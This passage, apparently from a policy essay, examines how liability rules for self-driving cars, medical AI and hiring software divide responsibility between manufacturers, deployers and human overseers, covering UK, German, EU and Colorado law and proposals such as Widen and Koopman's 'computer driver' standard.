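American anaesthesia is a better example, though it also doesn't involve AI. In the early 1980s, anaesthesiologists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. Their professional society began studying closed malpractice claims and found many injuries that better monitoring of patients' breathing and oxygen could have prevented. It adopted monitoring standards, and both deaths and premiums later fell. Lawsuits had provided the motive and much of the data, but they weren't the only cause of the improvement, because affordable oxygen monitors reached operating theatres in the same years.

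The society changed the equipment and the routine so that an alarm sounded when a patient's oxygen fell. The improvement therefore also didn't depend on frightened individuals paying closer attention. In the model's terms, the change raised the chance of detection, which no penalty on a single anaesthesiologist could have done.

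## Which rules would match liability to control?

American anaesthesiologists could change their own equipment when lawsuits became expensive, but the driver of a partially automated car can't redesign its software, and a recruiter can't retrain the tool that ranks applicants. Several new laws and proposals therefore shift liability towards the companies that can make these changes. The laws and proposals differ in who pays, whose behaviour the payment is likely to change, what an injured person must prove, and how much reason the overseer still has to be careful.

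### Giving each party a reason to take care

Economists who study accident law start from the principle that everyone who can reduce a risk at low cost should have a reason to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of a crash that does $1,000,000 of harm, for an expected loss of $300 a year. The driver can remove a third of the risk by keeping her phone out of reach, an inconvenience she would pay $60 a year to avoid. The manufacturer can remove another third by spending $60 a year on better sensors. Each $60 precaution prevents $100 of expected harm, so both are worth taking.

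| Who pays for crashes | Does the driver take her precaution? | Does the manufacturer take its precaution? | Yearly cost of precautions and crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | Yes | No | $260 |
| The manufacturer | No | Yes | $260 |
| Each pays half | No | No | $300 |
| The driver if she skipped her precaution, otherwise the manufacturer | Yes | Yes | $220 |

Splitting the loss evenly works worst here, because each party would have to spend $60 to save $50. The rule in the last row is close to one that Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi propose in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Under their rule, *manufacturer residual liability*, operators and victims bear the cost of accidents that their own negligence caused, and the manufacturer pays for the rest.

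Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) adds that the law can affect how often people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Under negligence law, a driver who supervises carefully isn't liable for the crashes that still happen, so the law gives her no reason to use the system less on roads where it performs badly. If the manufacturer pays for those crashes, it has a reason to block the system on those roads.

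This reasoning supports holding an operator liable for things she controls, such as whether she drinks before driving, but gives little support for holding her liable for lapses she can hardly avoid. Shavell later argued that liability also gives people less reason to take care when they can't pay the full judgment. A driver with only $50,000 to lose saves $5 on average by avoiding a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, even if the judgment against her would be far larger than $50,000.

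The residual rule also works poorly where lapses are predictable. Suppose drivers are negligent in half of the crashes that better sensors would prevent. Spending $60 on the sensors then saves the manufacturer only $50, so it leaves them out. A design that encourages more lapses also reduces the number of crashes the manufacturer pays for. Comparative fault reduces this problem if juries count the design against the manufacturer, as the jury in Miami did.

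### The moral-hazard objection

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. If the manufacturer or an insurer pays for every crash, critics can reasonably worry that the driver will stop watching the road.

Evidence from ordinary driving is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many passed no-fault insurance laws that limited drivers' liability to one another. They estimated that the reduction in liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. But David Loughran's 2001 study for the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents. The drivers in both studies were steering and braking themselves, so they could respond to liability by slowing down, but it is less clear that a supervisor can respond by staying alert.

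An overseer who is free of liability still has other reasons to be careful. A driver may die in a crash, and a recruiter may lose her job. The objection is therefore stronger for a reviewer who will never meet the people she harms than for a driver.

Moral hazard affects manufacturers too. A carmaker that expects the driver to pay has less reason to improve its driver monitoring. Keeping the overseer liable to preserve her incentives may weaken the incentives of a company that could have done more.

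### Immunity while the car drives itself

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects people from prosecution for how a car drives itself. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge* whenever the self-driving feature is on. If the car then speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, takes responsibility for how the car drives.

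The user keeps the immunity if the car returns control just before a collision that a careful and competent driver could no longer prevent. She generally loses it if the car issues a *transition demand*, which tells her to take over, and the time allowed runs out. Even then, she keeps it if the offence happened because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences after she has chosen to leave the car. It also doesn't protect someone who deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its approved conditions.

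A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time to take over had not run out, and she will probably need the car's records to do so. In its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government says it expects cars to log when they start and stop driving themselves, and cites a recommendation that they also log each transition demand. Without such a log, the defendant would have to prove what the car had done, even though she has the least access to the data.

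Victims claim compensation under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays, and the person in the driver's seat can also claim for her own injuries. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer under product liability law. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that the insurer can exclude or limit its liability if someone modified the car without authorisation or failed to install a required software update.

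These rules largely answer the moral-hazard objection. The government may authorise a car only if it can travel safely without anyone monitoring it, so the immunity removes liability for a task the user no longer has. She must still be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. She may watch the built-in screen, which switches off when she needs to take over, but she may not use a mobile phone. A penalty can plausibly influence whether she meets each of these duties.

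The Act does not protect the driver of a Level 2 car, who remains responsible throughout. Buyers therefore need to know which kind of car they have. From 7 January 2027, companies may not describe a car to British customers as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government recognises it as such, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Autopilot" is not a protected term, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to mislead people into thinking that a car can safely drive itself.

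Nobody can rely on the immunity until the government begins to authorise cars. Permits for automated taxi and bus services became available in May 2026, but CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation, including the authorisation scheme, only in the second half of 2027.

Germany has no such immunity. It amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow drivers of highly automated cars to turn their attention away from the road. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when circumstances make it obvious that they should. The car's owner is strictly liable to people the car injures, up to €10 million per accident when the automated function caused the harm, and compulsory insurance covers this. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she wasn't at fault.

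A German victim, like a British one, therefore doesn't need to prove a software defect. But the duty to notice obvious circumstances still requires the driver to do some of the monitoring that the law otherwise allows her to stop. A court could decide after a crash that she should have noticed flashing lights ahead, even though she was lawfully reading her email.

### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

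The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have drafted rules for American states, including some for cars that share the driving with a human. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that courts treat the software as a *computer driver*. The computer driver would be negligent if it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay. If the car ran a red light, the victim would not have to find the fault in the code. Koopman told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that product liability should be "a last resort" for such crashes.

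Widen and Koopman's standard could make a manufacturer liable for a crash that a human driver would have avoided, even if its cars crash less often than human drivers do. Diamantis's test, which compares overall injury rates, would favour the manufacturer in the same case. Widen and Koopman's approach is better for the victim, and a manufacturer with a safer car would still benefit by facing fewer claims.

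Matching liability to control is harder when a human and a machine share the driving. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes four modes (conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing) and gives rules for when responsibility passes between human and machine. Koopman's summary, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), explains that two rules are meant to stop a supervising driver from becoming a moral crumple zone. One concerns the need for effective driver monitoring, and the other requires the driver to intervene when she could reasonably be expected to know that she should.

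Under these rules, George McGee would probably still be at fault for looking away, and Tesla would be responsible for monitoring that let him do it. The drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track are a harder case, because a court would have to decide when a reasonable supervisor stops waiting for the car to act.

Widen and Koopman's draft statute, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), adds a grace period after a takeover request, so that during part of the transition the human could not be at fault as a matter of law. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which applies in Europe but not in the United States, gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman ask whether ten seconds will always be enough, since a car could hand over control when a crash is already unavoidable. *Level 2 Automated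 Vehicle Safety* notes that people can easily need tens of seconds to respond to complex situations.

Any fixed period should therefore be a minimum, with courts free to excuse a slower response when the situation was difficult. A longer period also demands more of the manufacturer, because the car has to drive safely throughout it. At 60 mph, a car covers 880 feet in ten seconds.

The grace period creates little moral hazard because it is short. A driver who ignores the request becomes liable again within seconds, so she still has a reason to respond.

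### One failed takeover under three regimes

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 60 mph while its driver watches a film on the built-in screen, as the manufacturer permits. The car can't handle an accident scene ahead, so it gives her ten seconds to take over. Eight seconds later, as she reaches for the wheel, it hits a parked ambulance and injures a paramedic. An attentive human driver would have seen the ambulance and stopped.

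| | Ordinary American law | UK rules, once in force | Widen and Koopman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the paramedic? | The driver, the manufacturer or both, depending on the jury | The car's insurer, which may recover from the manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| What must the paramedic prove? | That the driver was careless, or that the design or warnings were defective | That the car caused the crash while driving itself | That the car drove less carefully than an attentive human would have |
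| Who has the most reason to change? | The driver, unless a defect is easy to prove | The insurer and, if it can recover its costs, the manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Why should the driver still take care? | A jury could find her at fault for any part of the journey | She can lose her immunity if she doesn't respond in time | She can be at fault once the grace period ends |

The American driver's position is the least certain. Widen and Koopman point out that the manufacturer's description of a car as Level 3 doesn't bind a criminal court, which could still hold her responsible for what the car did while the automation was on.

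The UK rules are the easiest for the paramedic, but they put less direct pressure on the manufacturer, because the insurer still has to prove that the car was defective. An insurer is much better able to do this than an injured person, because it has money and experts and may see the same fault in hundreds of claims.

Now suppose the driver ignores the request and the car hits the ambulance after 20 seconds without slowing down. An American jury would probably put much of the blame on her. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, her grace period would probably have ended, so she could share the fault with the manufacturer. In the UK she might keep her immunity from prosecution, because the car should have dealt safely with her failure to respond. If she presents enough evidence that it didn't, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did. One reason to protect her, even though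 she ignored the request, is that drivers will sometimes fall ill or fail to notice, and only the manufacturer can design the car to stop when they do.

### Easier proof against manufacturers in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive mainly changes what an injured person must prove. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product.

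A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Htin overstates this rule by saying that courts must presume the causal link because of the complexity alone. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

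Overseers may benefit most from the directive's rule on third parties. Someone else's mistake doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes a victim, even if it contributed to the harm. If defective software and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient can claim the full loss from the manufacturer. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. That should make it harder for a manufacturer to rely on having told users to check every result.

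The directive doesn't protect the radiologist from liability. The patient can still sue her for negligence, and the manufacturer may be able to claim a contribution from her or her hospital under national law. The moral-hazard objection therefore barely applies, since her own duty of care stays the same. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects would usually have to rely on other laws.

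The EU had planned a second law for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Overseers lost less from the withdrawal of the proposed directive than one might expect. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a person who had acted after considering an AI system's advice, because courts could trace that harm to the human decision. If a doctor accepted a bad recommendation and harmed a patient, the directive would not have helped the patient sue the software company. The drafters treated the doctor's decision as a reason the claim needed no special rules, although that decision also makes the doctor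 the easiest person to sue.

### Dividing fault between companies

A new Colorado law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 with automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), courts hearing claims under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws must decide how much of the fault lies with the tool's developers and how much with its deployers.

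Colorado's statute creates no new right to sue, so an applicant who sues over a discriminatory rejection still has to prove discrimination. The statute divides fault between companies and doesn't include the recruiter who approved the rejection. It also voids contract terms that would make the software supplier or the employer cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory conduct, though both may still buy insurance.

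The rule has a gap that could let the developer escape liability. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". A developer could write instructions that require a careful human review of every rejection, knowing that few deployers will do one. When a deployer skips the review, the developer can argue that this wasn't the intended use. The words "marketed" and "advertised" limit this tactic, because a developer that sells its tool as a way to save reviewers' time would find the argument harder to make.

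Colorado's rule also doesn't create joint and several liability, so an applicant could lose part of her compensation if one company can't pay. To protect victims in such cases, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would make anyone who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable for the harm. If jurors wrongly shifted fault from the AI to a user with no money, that would not reduce what the victim could collect, as long as a careless deployer could pay.

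This would give deployers a reason to choose solvent suppliers and competent users, but it could greatly increase a user's liability. Suppose a self-employed reviewer is 10% at fault for a $500,000 loss, and the deployer, which is 90% at fault, is bankrupt. Under several liability she owes $50,000. Under the proposal she could owe the full $500,000, and her right to recover $450,000 from the deployer would be worth little. An exception limited to companies would give victims most of the same protection without making individual users pay a bankrupt deployer's share.

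### Making deployers show that oversight works

Some proposals would restrict when an organisation can rely on an overseer. Green wants government agencies to show evidence that their planned form of human oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it put a human in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do. For example, the deployer would have to train overseers on the system's failures as well as its normal operation. In sentencing, software might require judges to enter their own reasoning before it shows them a risk score.

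Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. Testing how many errors overseers catch would be more informative than checking whether they meet these conditions.

A company could run such a test by planting known errors in the ordinary work. Airport security systems already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If a company planted 100 errors among its hiring recommendations and recruiters caught 60, it would know that they catch roughly 50% to 70% of errors of that kind. Planting errors also makes them more common, which might help people stay alert. The test would be misleading if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

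The test result could then affect liability. A company that had never tested its recruiters could not use their presence as a defence. If a company had tested them and found that they caught 60% of errors, it would have accepted that they would miss the other 40%, so a missed error would not be enough to show that a recruiter had been careless.

She could instead answer for her process, such as whether she opened the applicant's CV. She would then still have a reason to do the part of the job she controls, which meets much of the moral-hazard objection. Patil and colleagues warn that employees can follow an approved procedure without thinking. Planted errors would help here too, because if recruiters follow the procedure and still miss the errors, the company knows it needs a better one.

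Htin proposes a different rule for developers. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would spare the victim the very difficult task of proving negligence, but it could also protect a developer that documented every step and still sold a tool that no one can supervise.

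Htin also wants deployers to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that all hospitals learn of a fault found in one. Many of these reports would have to come from overseers, who may keep quiet if a report can be used against them. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. A similar rule for AI would protect a nurse who reported that she had almost approved a lethal dose, but not one who had knowingly ignored a warning.
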